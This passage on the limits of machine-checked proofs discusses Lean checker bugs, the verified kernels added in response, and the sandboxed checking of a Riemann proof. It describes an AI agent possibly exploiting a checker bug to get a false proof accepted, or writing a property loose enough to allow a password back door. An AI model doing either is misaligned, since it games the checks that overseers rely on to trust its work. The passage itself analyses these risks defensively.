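Proof checking depends less on the author's honesty, but checkers can have bugs, and an agent could in principle exploit one to get a false proof accepted. After bugs were found in Lean's official checker in August, its developers responded by supplying four others, including one verified by a proof that it can't accept contradictory results (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For the Riemann proof, volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy that couldn't execute any malicious code hidden in the original files. These measures are mostly precautions. Breitner, who led the work on the verified checker, has not seen an AI agent try to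 exploit bugs in Lean unless someone told it to (2026, *Riemann con leche*).

Even a perfect checker covers only the property someone chose to prove. A back door that lets in anyone with a secret password doesn't have to crash the program, so the proofs for the 123 libraries would not rule one out. An agent that wrote both the code and the property could write a property that allows the back door. Someone who didn't trust the agent would have to write the property herself, or at least read it closely enough to notice what was missing.
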